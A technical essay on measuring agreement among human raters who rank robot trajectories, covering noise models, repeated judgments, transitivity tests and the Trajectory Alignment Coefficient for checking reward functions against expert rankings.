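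A set of utilities is easy to confuse with a group of raters. If half a panel equates a close pass with 1 minute and the other half with 3, the panel is also split between F and S, but each rater would choose without hesitation and would not press "cannot compare".

### Raters who answer different questions

Sometimes no utility function fits the rankings because the question itself is flawed. In 2023, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein ran a small survey to test whether more intelligent entities behave more coherently, as many arguments about the dangers of AI assume. Four people listed 60 entities, made up of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five people sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. All of them had or were working towards a PhD, and most had experience in both neuroscience and machine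 learning. They didn't know the hypothesis, and each sorter saw the list in a random order.

Sohl-Dickstein averaged the ranks and found that more intelligent entities tended to rank as less coherent. This was true within each group of living creatures, organisations and machine learning models. The raters largely agreed about intelligence, but their coherence rankings differed wildly. He concluded that we should be suspicious of what the coherence question was measuring.

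The instructions help explain the disagreement. They described coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". The three phrasings were meant to reduce ambiguity, but they can lead to different rankings. For example, a delivery robot might always head for its destination but keep getting stuck on the same kerb. A single goal explains its behaviour very well, yet the behaviour is self-undermining. One expert could rank this robot near the top and another near the bottom, and both would have followed the instructions.

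Sohl-Dickstein himself raises a more serious objection, which is that people may rate intelligent entities as less coherent because their plans are harder to understand. He suggests that crows may be just as coherent as sea anemones, but that we understand fewer of the things crows do. In that case, the raters measured how well they could follow an entity's behaviour, and we can learn little about coherence from the main result. Raters also had trouble comparing very different entities. At least one person ranked every organisation above every individual human for intelligence, partly because they had no other way to compare them.

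He notes that the relationship between intelligence and coherence was large compared with the standard errors. This doesn't answer the objection, because averages can be stable even when raters agree little. For six raters with a mean rho of only 0.2, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average ranks a reliability of 0.60. Averaging also wouldn't remove an error that all six shared, such as confusing coherence with being easy to understand.

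When experts interpret the question differently, their pooled rankings look like evidence of an ill-defined utility, but each interpretation may have a consistent order. Sohl-Dickstein proposes varying the definition of coherence to see how the results change. For trajectories, a researcher could randomly assign experts to answer either "Which run came closer to the robot's goal?" or "Which run interfered less with its own progress?" If agreement is high within each group and low between them, the experts can judge the runs, and the original disagreement came from the ambiguity of the question. He also suggests replacing the sorting task with pairwise comparisons, which would have the added benefit of revealing any cycles.

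### Redescribing the trajectories

A general objection applies to everything above about cycles. If an expert prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, "A when the alternative is B" may be a different option from "A when the alternative is C". If B and C are split in the same way, the three comparisons involve six different options, each of which appears only once, so no cycle is possible and a utility function always exists.

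Context influences people's preferences. *Rational inference of relative preferences* cites studies in which preferences changed systematically when only the set of available options changed. It treats an option's desirability as relative to that set, and concludes from observed behaviour that individual options don't have fixed utilities.

But the redescription makes the utility function uninformative. Five runs become 20 options, each with its own number, and those numbers can fit all 1,024 possible patterns of answers, even those of a rater who tossed a coin, so no answer could count against the function. It also can't be used to predict the answer for a new pair, since "A when the alternative is F" is another option, whose number nobody has estimated. Nor can it be used for training, because a robot on the street produces one run, with no alternative to compare it with, so nothing determines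 which of A's numbers applies.

The redescription doesn't restore completeness either. An expert who can't compare F with S still can't when we rename them "F when the alternative is S" and "S when the alternative is F". We could assign them numbers, but we would be inventing a comparison the expert couldn't make.

Some redescriptions are legitimate. When a rater wanted the robot to stay on the road or stay on the pavement, no reward per step could fit until the state recorded how the robot had reached the junction. Adding this detail was legitimate because it was a feature of the run itself, applied to every other run, and gave a reason for the preference. Broome proposed a similar restriction in 1991, that we should treat two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Suppose the expert explains that C beat A because A's video had sound in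 that comparison alone, and the motor was screeching. Then "A with a screeching motor" is a fair description, and a researcher can test it by checking whether the same expert marks down other runs with a screeching motor.

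## Telling noise from an ill-defined utility

Suppose many raters each compare runs A and B once. In one case, they all share a utility function in which A is better by 1, and each picks A with probability 0.731, as Bradley–Terry predicts. In another, 73.1% of the raters always pick A and the rest always pick B. Two randomly chosen raters agree with probability 0.731² + 0.269², or 61%, in both cases.

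Any given set of answers to this one pair is equally likely in both worlds, as with the anonymous answers from the speed and distance camps. Every agreement coefficient, including W, alpha and tau, therefore has the same distribution in both worlds, so a better coefficient wouldn't help tell them apart.

The worlds come apart when the same raters answer again. In the first, a rater repeats the earlier answer 61% of the time, and in the second, always. Most real panels are somewhere in between, with each rater picking A with their own probability p. If a rater's two answers are otherwise independent, then

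repeat rate − agreement rate = 2 Var(p),

where Var(p) is the variance of p across raters. The difference is zero if all raters have the same p, and it grows as their lasting preferences diverge.

In Birnbaum (2011), *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, 327 people made the same ten choices between gambles twice. On one of these choices, 256 people (78%) gave the same answer both times. Based on the overall split of answers, two different people would agree on that choice only 55% of the time. So people's answers were noisy, but there were also lasting differences between people.

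Now suppose the raters have no settled view of A and B. Each judges by whatever comes to mind, which favours A with probability 0.731. They repeat their answers 61% of the time, exactly as noisy raters with a shared utility do. Repeated judgments can separate variation within raters from differences between them, but we need other evidence to tell whether a utility function underlies the variation.

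### A design with repeats

After a delay, each expert sees some of the earlier pairs again, mixed with new ones and without their earlier answers. The researcher swaps the left and right videos in the repeated pairs, so that an expert who always picks the left-hand video has a repeat rate of zero instead of looking perfectly consistent.

The form has separate buttons for "equally good" and "cannot compare", and a field for a short reason. After collecting the repeat judgments, the researcher clarifies the question and runs another round. Half the experts should get the old wording in that round, so that the researcher can see how much of any change is due to the clarification.

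*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a simple version of this design for responses from a language model. Ten people returned after three days and judged the same pairs, with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each person had a fixed preference on every pair and made independent errors at rate e, they would reverse their choice with probability 2e(1 − e). A 32% reversal rate would then imply a 20% error rate.

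When people had first called one response "much" better, they repeated their choice 74% of the time, compared with 59% when they had called it "slightly" better. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. The difference between the two rates is in the direction noise models predict, but with only 46 and 29 comparisons it isn't statistically significant.

Repeat rates are most useful when compared with agreement rates on the same scale. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, in reversed order, their new rating of overall similarity was within one point of the old one in all 24 cases. Different annotators were within one point of each other in 78% of comparisons. If annotators matched themselves no better than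 they matched each other, all 24 repeat ratings would be this close about once in 400 times. The annotators probably had lasting differences in how they judged similarity, although these 24 cases may not be typical of all the pairs.

The reasons raters give help show what those lasting differences are. If raters 1 and 2 keep choosing B "because it arrived sooner" and raters 3 and 4 keep choosing C "because it kept its distance", the panel is split over values. But a short list of reasons may be too coarse. *Tracing How Annotators Think* recorded whether annotators chose a text for being more helpful, more accurate, more concise or less harmful, and found that the link between these reasons and agreement fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

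The same researchers tracked how annotators read the texts. Those who went back and forth between the two texts at least twice disagreed more often, which the researchers interpret as indecision. A video player could record the same behaviour for trajectories without extra effort from the experts.

The group with the old wording is important because agreement can rise without any clarification. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored a subset of texts a second time. Their new scores correlated at 0.68, whereas their first scores had correlated very weakly. Each annotator's new scores also agreed more with the other's new scores than with their own old ones. The subset deliberately included texts on which the annotators had first differed by more than 50 points. Some of those differences were presumably accidental and would have shrunk in a second round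 anyway.

### Separating stable differences from error

Generalizability theory, which educational researchers developed to study test scores, expresses the same idea in terms of variance. It treats the score that a rater gives a trajectory as a sum:

score = overall average + trajectory effect + rater effect + interaction + error.

The trajectory effect is how good raters on average consider the run, and the rater effect is how generous a rater is overall. The interaction is a rater's lasting tendency to score a particular run higher or lower than those two effects predict, for example because the rater cares more about speed. The error is whatever would change if the same rater judged the run again. If these parts are independent, their variances add up:

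σ²(score) = σ²(trajectory) + σ²(rater) + σ²(interaction) + σ²(error).

With one score per rater and trajectory, we can't separate the last two. If rater 4 puts run C two places higher than the others do, the cause could be a lasting preference or an accident, and either would change the score in the same way. Verhelst (2004), in *Generalizability Theory*, explains that we can then estimate only the sum of the two variances, usually called the "residual". Even a large design has this problem if it has no repeats. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) estimates 31 effects from a design with five factors, but the highest-order interaction still can't be separated from the error.

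For the robot panel, the total variance of the ranks is 2.5. The rater component is zero because every rater assigns the same five ranks. The trajectory component is 1.54, or 62% of the total, and this share equals the mean rho between raters. The remaining 0.96, or 38%, is interaction and error combined.

A second round of rankings would divide that 38%. For complete rankings, with r for the mean rho between different raters and s for the mean rho between a rater's own two rankings, the shares are:

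| Component | Share of variance | If s = 0.90 | If s = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | r | 62% | 62% |
| Interaction | s − r | 28% | 0% |
| Error | 1 − s | 10% | 38% |

If s is 0.90, most of the disagreement would remain no matter how carefully the experts worked. If s is 0.62, the experts agree with each other as much as they agree with themselves, and nothing suggests that they have different utilities.

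The components also indicate which data to collect next. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, gives an invented study of writing skill in which several raters score each person's essays on several prompts. The variance is 0.25 between people, 0.15 for the interaction between people and prompts, 0.04 for the interaction between people and raters, and 0.12 for the residual. Averaging the scores divides each interaction by the number of prompts or raters, and the residual by the product of the two. With three prompts and two raters, the error variance for comparing people is 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09, so the coefficient is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74. Doubling the raters raises it to 0.78, while doubling the prompts instead raises it to 0.82.

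The contrast can be much larger. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) ranked four models under 36 versions of the surrounding prompt, called "wrappers", which are treated here as raters. W was only 0.066, equivalent to a mean rho of 0.04. The generalizability coefficient was 0.018. It would rise to only 0.021 with unlimited test items but to 0.541 with unlimited wrappers, because the order of the models depended much more on the wrapper than on the items.

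If the experts' disagreement is mostly interaction, asking the same four experts ten more times barely improves the estimate of what experts in general think. Recruiting more experts improves the estimate, but the result is a precise average of differing preferences.

Researchers who want to rank agents instead of runs also need multiple runs of each agent, because raters can agree about a run that isn't typical of the agent. Verhelst gives the example of a young musician who plays a piece once, unusually badly, in front of a whole jury. All the jurors give a low score, so they agree about the performance but may be wrong about the musician. Similarly, all the raters of a trajectory watch the same recording, so a lucky run can lead them all to overrate the agent, and adding raters doesn't correct the error.

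### Checking the noise model by simulation

To check whether a single utility with noise would produce the observed rankings, a researcher can fit the noise model, use it to simulate perhaps a thousand panels of the same size, and compute W for each. If the observed W is lower than nearly all the simulated values, the model doesn't account for the disagreement.

W is a weak check by itself, though, because the researcher fitted the model to the same rankings that W summarizes. The two six-rater panels both have a W of 0.8, but one has two opposed groups and the other has all six orders of A, B and C. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the pairwise comparisons gives the same model for both panels, with A, B and C equally good and D and E far behind. Values of W simulated from this model average 0.83, and comparing the observed W with them gives the same verdict on both panels.

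The orders are more informative. In the panel with two groups, every rater puts the top three in one order or its reverse. The probability of this under the fitted model is (2/6)⁵, or about 0.4%. A researcher should choose such a pattern before looking at the data, because every panel is unusual in some way. For example, the chance that six raters produce all six orders is only 1.5%, but nobody would take that as evidence of groups.

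Cycle counts give a further check if the raters compared every pair separately. With five runs spaced 0.9 apart, the spacing that matched the robot panel's tau, Bradley–Terry predicts an average of 0.85 cycles per rater, so a few cycles among four raters would not be evidence against a utility function. Raters who chose at random would average 2.5 cycles each, so ten cycles among the four raters would mean that the fitted model greatly overestimates their consistency.

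If a cycle is more common than its reverse, the imbalance could come from truly cyclic preferences or from noise that differs from what the model assumes. In Bradley–Terry, the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A is exactly as likely as its reverse, so a large imbalance counts against that model. But if the true order is A, B, C and raters err on 10% of pairs regardless of the gap, the first cycle is nine times as likely as the reverse, because it needs one error and the reverse needs two.

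Repeating the questions also improves the comparison between one utility and a mixture, because a researcher can hold out the second round of answers for testing. In both of the worlds we started with, a one-utility model assigns a geometric mean probability of 56% to raters' second answers on A versus B. A model that also uses each rater's first answer gets close to 100% in the world with fixed preferences, but does no better than the one-utility model in the other.

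### Transitivity when answers vary

When a rater compares the same pair many times, the result is a percentage, which makes a cycle less obvious to define. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky published what became the best-known evidence for cyclic preferences. Eight people compared five gambles, seeing each of the ten pairs 20 times. Tversky counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time, and found that some people's preferences were cyclic.

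Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that the majorities of a person's choices can form a cycle even if the person never has a cyclic preference. This is Condorcet's paradox within one person. Suppose a rater judges runs by speed, distance or smoothness, each a third of the time, and the resulting orders are ABC, BCA and CAB. Like the three experts with those rankings, the rater then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A two thirds of the time each, although each answer comes from a transitive order.

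They propose a different test. In any single order, if X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X is above Z. If the rater's answers come from a changing set of such orders, the percentages must therefore satisfy the triangle inequality

P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − P(X over Z) ≤ 1

for every choice of three options. For up to five options, the inequalities are also sufficient. If all of them hold, some mixture of orders produces exactly those percentages.

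The rater with shifting attention passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. The rater from the previous section who always prefers whichever run wins on two of the three criteria fails, because 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. A rater who chooses X over Y 90% of the time, Y over Z 90% of the time and X over Z 70% of the time also fails, since the sum is 1.1, even though the majority choices form a consistent ranking. As *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* points out, passing one of the two tests doesn't imply passing the other.

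Regenwetter and colleagues applied the inequalities to Tversky's data and found that six of the eight people had percentages that broke at least one. Only one person's violations were statistically significant, and Tversky had selected the eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles.

Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students who had not been preselected, and added two new sets of gambles. Only one student violated the inequalities significantly, in two of the three sets. The experiment could easily have detected larger violations, because when they simulated data from 1,000 randomly chosen alternatives to their model, the test rejected the model 77% of the time.

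They also found that the number of circular triads is a poor predictor of whether a data set significantly violates the inequalities. The two data sets with significant violations had 29 and 46 circular triads, but twelve data sets without a significant violation had more than 29. Some of those twelve fitted the inequalities perfectly.

Birnbaum agrees that Tversky's evidence is weak but thinks the inequalities are too lenient. Suppose a rater judges all three pairs of A, B and C 100 times. In 66 rounds the answers are A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 they are the reverse. Every round is a cycle, but the percentages satisfy the inequality, because 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98. A researcher would see the cycles by looking at each round as a whole. Birnbaum reports an estimate, based on complete rounds and repeated choices, that only 1% of the 327 people were truly intransitive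 on a set of three gambles.

One of the 18 students shows how hard individual cases are to judge. This student usually chose C over B, D over C and E over D, but also B over E, and made all four of these choices in 12 of 20 rounds. Birnbaum calculates that if choices were independent and came from transitive orders, the chance of 12 or more such rounds would be at most 0.8%. But such a pattern could have appeared in any of five sets of four gambles, so he doesn't claim that it was real. The same student's p-value on the triangle inequalities was 0.09.

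Some sets of options may make stable cycles more common. According to *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence*, Butler and Pogrebna used gambles based on a paradox in which each option beats the next more often than not, and concluded that the cycles reflected real intransitive preferences. Runs have a similar structure when each beats the next on two of three criteria. So experts who judge robots may have cyclic preferences too, even though Ranyard and Taylor report in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that recent research has cast doubt on cycles in Tversky's task.

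Passing the triangle test doesn't prove that a rater has one lasting utility function. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* tested patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe, who chose between each pair of five items 15 times. Their preferences were transitive but unstable, so such a rater may have a utility function at every moment, but one that soon changes.

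### What each pattern suggests

The repeats, the extra buttons and the clarified round can produce several patterns:

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Would more raters help? |
|---|---|---|
| Low agreement, low repeatability | Noise around a shared utility, or no settled preference | Yes if there is a shared utility, because independent errors average out |
| Low agreement, high repeatability | Different utility functions, or different interpretations of the question | Only to measure how common each view is |
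| A rater repeats the same cycle | No utility function fits that rater | No, except to see how many raters have the cycle |
| A rater repeatedly refuses to compare the same pair | Incomparability, or too little information | No, unless the new raters know something relevant |
| Agreement returns after clarification | The original question was ambiguous | No, a clearer question is cheaper and works better |

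When agreement and repeatability are both low, a few obvious pairs can again show whether the raters are paying attention. Raters who are consistent on those pairs but not on B and C may find B and C almost equally good, or may have no settled way to trade speed against distance. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the order of two sentences in the instructions, may help distinguish these cases. A rater with a weak preference for B should keep roughly the same preference, while one who makes up an answer on the spot may answer differently when the wording changes.

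High repeatability with low agreement is the easiest pattern to misread. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes annotators who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Each annotator can be perfectly consistent, so repeating the question would not reveal the misunderstanding. The paper recommends methods that represent differences in values if those caused the disagreement, but if different interpretations caused it, the researcher should fix the question. The clarified round helps to identify the cause. If raters 3 and 4 still prefer C after learning that the question is about all aspects of a good delivery, they probably care more about distance.

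A stable refusal is also ambiguous. An expert may be unable to compare F with S because nothing settles how many minutes a close pass is worth, or because the video doesn't show how close the robot came. More footage would resolve the second case. If the expert still refuses to compare them, the researcher can apply the small-improvement test from the previous section.

### Misleading repeats

Memory can make a noisy rater look consistent. If a rater would repeat 61% of answers without remembering them, but remembers and copies half of the earlier answers, the observed repeat rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.61, or about 80%. Distinctive videos are probably easier to remember than gambles, so a video of a robot nearly hitting a cyclist is a bad choice for a repeated question.

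Regenwetter and colleagues put several other choices between repeats and added decoys, but Birnbaum doubts that any number of decoys guarantees independence. He found that 15 of the 18 students in their data gave less similar answers in rounds that were further apart. Their preferences, or their ways of judging, had apparently changed during the experiment. A longer delay therefore makes people less likely to remember their earlier answers, but gives their real preferences more time to change. With three rounds, a researcher can compare a short delay with a long one.

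*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that asking people the same question again takes time and money and can encourage carelessness, distraction and lower standards when they are tired. If experts rarely repeat their earlier answers at the end of a long session, that may be poor evidence of the preferences they had at the start.

Raters may also construct a preference while answering. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research in which people chose one option over another but scored the other higher when asked to rate both. They accept that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts can have a real but weak preference. The problem arises when answers depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of presentation. A rater who always sees the same irrelevant cue will repeat the same answer, so high repeatability doesn't rule out this dependence. Repeating some pairs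 in a different format, for example as scores instead of choices, can help detect it.

Such errors needn't cancel out across raters. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two data sets leaned in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This weakens the case for simply adding more raters of the same kind, because if their errors lean the same way, a larger panel will estimate the wrong answer more precisely. The change doesn't show that the new majority was right, since the removed annotators may also have had different values.

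If the experts discuss the runs, they may agree because they conform. Verhelst warns that joint decisions make the results of a generalizability study misleading and useless, and that raters must work independently. Suppose the robot panel talks for ten minutes and everyone adopts rater 1's ranking. W becomes 1, and both the interaction and the error seem to vanish, whether rater 1 pointed out something the others had missed or was just the most confident. To avoid this, the researcher should send the clarification to each expert separately, without anyone else's answers. If discussion is unavoidable, having each expert rank the runs again in private a week later will show whether they still hold the view they adopted.

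A small study can easily miss lasting preferences. Suppose the pooled answers suggest a typical utility gap of 1, so that noise alone predicts a repeat rate of 61%, but the experts actually have fixed preferences and make errors 10% of the time, which gives a repeat rate of 82%. With ten repeats, only ten matches are significant at the 5% level, because noise alone produces nine or more in 5.1% of cases. The experts match all ten only 14% of the time, so the study will usually miss their lasting preferences. With 40 repeats, 30 matches are enough, and the experts reach that number 91% of the time.

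This calculation assumes that the repeats are independent. Forty repeats from one expert, or from pairs that all include run A, contain less information than forty from many experts and unrelated runs. The four robot experts could provide 40 repeats if each expert judged all ten pairs again, but these pairs involve only five runs, so the real chance of detecting lasting preferences would be lower than 91%.

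## Checking a proposed metric against the rankings

Researchers often collect rankings to test whether an existing reward function or other metric orders runs as experts do. The obvious check is to correlate the two orders. The result depends not only on the metric but also on how noisy the raters are, which runs they ranked, and whether they share a utility function.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

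Muslimani and colleagues propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) for this check. TAC is Kendall's tau-b between a person's preferences over a set of runs and a reward function's ranking of the same runs. The reward function ranks runs by total reward, or by average total reward when chance is involved.

The reward function in the self-driving example gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, so it ranks a car that crashes one time in ten above a parked one. Muslimani and colleagues expect a person to prefer the parked car. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

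TAC rises to 1 if a crash is worth −200, or any other value below −90, because the risky car then averages less than zero. A perfect TAC therefore doesn't show that the reward function has the right numbers. Ranking more gambles would narrow the range. For example, if the person prefers a car that crashes one time in a hundred to a parked one, a crash can't be worse than −990.

TAC uses only the pairs that the person compared. If the person can't compare the risky car with the parked one, TAC leaves that pair out and the original reward function scores 1. If the person finds them equally good, TAC counts the pair as a tie and the function scores 0.91. A form with one button for both answers would therefore leave it unclear which score is correct.

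The method also assumes that the person's preferences are transitive, but rater 1's pairwise comparisons of the robot's runs formed a cycle among A, B and C. The highest TAC a reward function can get on those answers is 0.84, which it reaches by treating the three runs as equal. A reward function that ranks all five runs without ties and agrees with the rater on nine of the ten pairs scores only 0.80.

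Two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour should get the same score. Muslimani and colleagues prove that TAC meets this requirement for two kinds of change to the rewards, in tasks that continue forever with later rewards discounted. One is multiplying every reward by a positive number and adding a constant at every step. If runs end at different times, a positive constant favours longer runs, so TAC can change.

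The other is potential-based shaping, a common way to speed up learning. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, so the total falls by Φ(start). Runs that start in the same state keep their order, but runs with different starts may not. Suppose two runs from different depots have totals of 5 and 3. If the first depot has a potential of 4 and the second has 0, the totals become 1 and 3. The researcher should therefore ask for comparisons only between runs with the same start.

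### Two studies with practitioners

In the 2025 study, 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world. The agent's goal is to avoid hunger, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. Participants saw a domain expert's supposed ranking of 12 recordings. They chose the reward function that trained the better agent 65% of the time without TAC, 93% with it, and 95% when a plot also showed how the two rankings differed.

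In 11 of the 12 pairs, the choice was easy in one respect, because one reward function trained agents that avoided hunger for fewer than 2 of 200 steps on average, while the other's agents managed about 30 to 52. The study therefore shows that TAC helps people avoid bad reward functions, but provides little evidence that it helps them choose between good ones. The ranking also came from the task's own score rather than from an expert, so it had no noise and nobody could disagree with it.

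In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues later made a related criticism of the paper that introduced TAC. They argue that pairwise comparisons may fail to separate very good reward functions from moderately good ones. Their alternative generates a series of policies, each better than the last, and checks whether the reward function ranks them in that order. But it assumes that all the preferred runs come from a single expert policy that is optimal for one true reward, so it doesn't help when experts disagree.

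Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave eleven practitioners the harder task of tuning eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad. All of them saw the total reward their weights gave each recorded run in a set, and six also saw TAC. Agents trained on the final weights reached the pad in 63% of trials in the group with TAC and 20% in the group without it.

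The evidence is thin. Four of the five people without TAC produced agents that never reached the pad, and the fifth person's agents reached it 99% of the time, so the 20% comes entirely from that person. The reported p-value of 0.042 is one-sided, and the two-sided value is about 0.08.

This time the preferences came from a person: one author watched 148 pairs of clips and chose the better run in each. With only one labeller, the study couldn't measure disagreement between raters. In further experiments, the researchers used ratings from six or seven people per task, but trained a separate reward model on each person's ratings and averaged the results. Both TAC papers leave the question of how to combine several experts' preferences to future work.

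### How noise limits a metric's score

Even a metric that matches the raters' shared utility perfectly won't match their rankings perfectly, because the rankings contain errors. To find out how high it can score, suppose that each rater's ranks are the sum of the runs' true quality and an independent error. If the total variance is 1, the mean correlation between two raters, r, is the share that comes from true quality, since that is all they have in common. Averaging m raters leaves this share unchanged and divides the error variance, 1 − r, by m. The reliability of the average is therefore

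r / (r + (1 − r)/m) = mr / (1 + (m − 1)r),

which is the Spearman–Brown formula. Earlier, it gave the robot panel's average ranks a reliability of 0.87.

That figure compares the averages of two panels, and both contain error. A perfect metric contains none, so its expected correlation with one panel's average is the square root of the reliability, about 0.93. The limit is much lower when raters agree less or when there are fewer of them:

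| Mean rho between raters | One rater | Four raters | Ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A correlation of 0.70 is therefore nearly perfect for a panel of four with a mean rho of 0.20, but clearly short of the limit for the robot panel. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed dividing by the limit to estimate what the correlation would be without noise. This correction for attenuation is

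corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the average × reliability of the metric).

A reward function gives the same recording the same score every time, so its reliability is 1. For the robot panel, an observed correlation of 0.70 then corrects to 0.70/0.93, or about 0.75.

An AI judge is less reliable if its scores vary between attempts. If the scores from two attempts correlate at 0.80, correcting for noise in both the judge and the raters raises the correlation from 0.70 to 0.84. That figure describes the judge's average over many attempts, so a researcher who plans to run the judge only once should correct only for the raters' noise and report 0.75.

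The correction assumes that the raters share one underlying order, are about equally reliable, and make errors that are independent of each other and of the metric. If the raters and the metric both favour smooth-looking videos, the observed correlation is already too high, and the correction raises it further. It also assumes that the mean rho is accurate, which five runs can't guarantee. If too few runs produced a mean rho of 0.20, the correction would raise an observed correlation of 0.80 to 1.13, which is impossible.

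The formula applies to correlations such as rho, but TAC is based on tau. If a rater errs on a fraction ε of pairs, a perfect reward function has an expected tau of 1 − 2ε with that rater, and two such raters have an expected tau of (1 − 2ε)² with each other. The limit for TAC against one rater is then the square root of the mean tau between raters, or 0.68 for the robot panel. The limit is lower if raters err more on close pairs than on obvious ones.

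The highest TAC of any participant in the Lunar Lander study was 0.81. If the author who labelled the clips made errors on 10% of pairs, no reward function could be expected to score above 0.80, so that participant had no room left to improve. There was still room if the labels contained no errors. Having the author label some of the pairs again would have helped to tell these cases apart.

Noise lowers the scores but doesn't necessarily change which reward function scores highest. Muslimani and colleagues prove this for a method that trains reward models on a smooth version of TAC, in the limit where that version becomes TAC itself. The proof assumes that some reward function fits all the correct labels and that the labeller errs less than half the time on every pair. This robustness is a drawback when the raters are divided. In the panel where four raters care about speed and two about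 distance, the two are a minority on every pair, so the method would treat their preferences as errors and learn the order preferred by the other four.

### Correcting for noise that isn't there

The correction is meaningless if the raters disagree because they have different utilities. In the earlier panel of six, three raters rank the runs A, B, C, D, E and three rank them C, B, A, D, E. If none of them ever makes a mistake, their mean rho is still 0.76, so Spearman–Brown gives a reliability of 0.95 and a limit of 0.97, even though their average contains no noise.

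A metric that ranks the runs A, B, C, D, E matches the first group perfectly. Its correlation with the average ranks is 0.89, which corrects to 0.92, so it seems slightly flawed. Another metric treats A, B and C as equal and ranks D and E below them. Its correlation is 1, which corrects to 1.03, although none of the six raters thinks A, B and C are equal. The metric that matches no rater therefore gets the higher corrected score. A researcher should use the correction only after checking, for example with repeated judgements, that the raters plausibly share a utility.

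### Comparing the metric with one rater at a time

A more informative check is to ask whether the metric agrees with each rater as well as the other raters do. Suppose a metric ranks the robot's runs A, B, D, C, E. Its correlation with the average ranks of the four-rater panel is 0.74, or 0.80 after correction. The last three columns of this table give each rater's correlation with the average of the other three, with a single other rater (the mean rho), and with the metric:

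| Rater | Average of all four | Average of the other three | One other rater | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

The correlations in the first column are inflated because each rater's own ranks are part of the average. Even raters who answered at random would correlate at about 0.5 with an average of four that included them. Leaving the rater out of the average removes this inflation, and the correlation for rater 4 falls from 0.71 to 0.51.

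On average, the metric correlates with the raters at 0.63, about as well as one rater does with another (0.62) but less well than an average of three raters does (0.72). By this measure, it could replace one member of the panel but not three. However, the metric predicts rater 2 better than the other three raters do, and predicts raters 3 and 4 worse than a typical single rater does.

The metric ranks C fourth, and only raters 3 and 4 prefer C to B. If B was the faster run and C kept farther from pedestrians, the metric probably gives distance less weight than these two raters do. With only five runs, swapping two adjacent runs in a ranking changes rho by 0.1, so a researcher would need more runs to confirm this.

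### When raters and the benchmark diverge

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) checks whether simulated robots with high benchmark scores also did what people intended. In iterative reward design, a language model writes a reward function, an agent trains on it, and the model revises it based on the results. Two of the researchers rated 257 clips from 22 tasks without knowing which method had produced each one. They judged how fully the agent had completed the task and, for most tasks, how natural its behaviour was.

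The ratings of completion matched the benchmark scores much better in some domains than in others:

| Domain | Clips | Tasks | Rho with benchmark | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arms (Meta-World) | 79 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| Simple moving bodies (MuJoCo) | 41 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Care of patients (Assistax) | 70 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling (HumanoidBench) | 67 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |
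| All | 257 | 22 | 0.58 | 0.37 to 0.76 |

Rater noise explains little of the shortfall. Both raters judged completion on 24 of the clips, with a rho of 0.83 between them, so a perfect benchmark would have an expected correlation of about 0.91 with one rater. That is roughly the right limit here, because most clips had only one rater. Dividing the overall correlation of 0.58 by 0.91 raises it only to 0.64. The 0.83 may be too high for any single domain, because it pools tasks of different difficulty and comes from few clips.

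The low correlations in the last two domains seem to have different causes. In the patient-care tasks, the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark, which used information they lacked. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the raters often couldn't see whether the tool was touching its target. They also couldn't see the contact force, which in one scratching task exceeded 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

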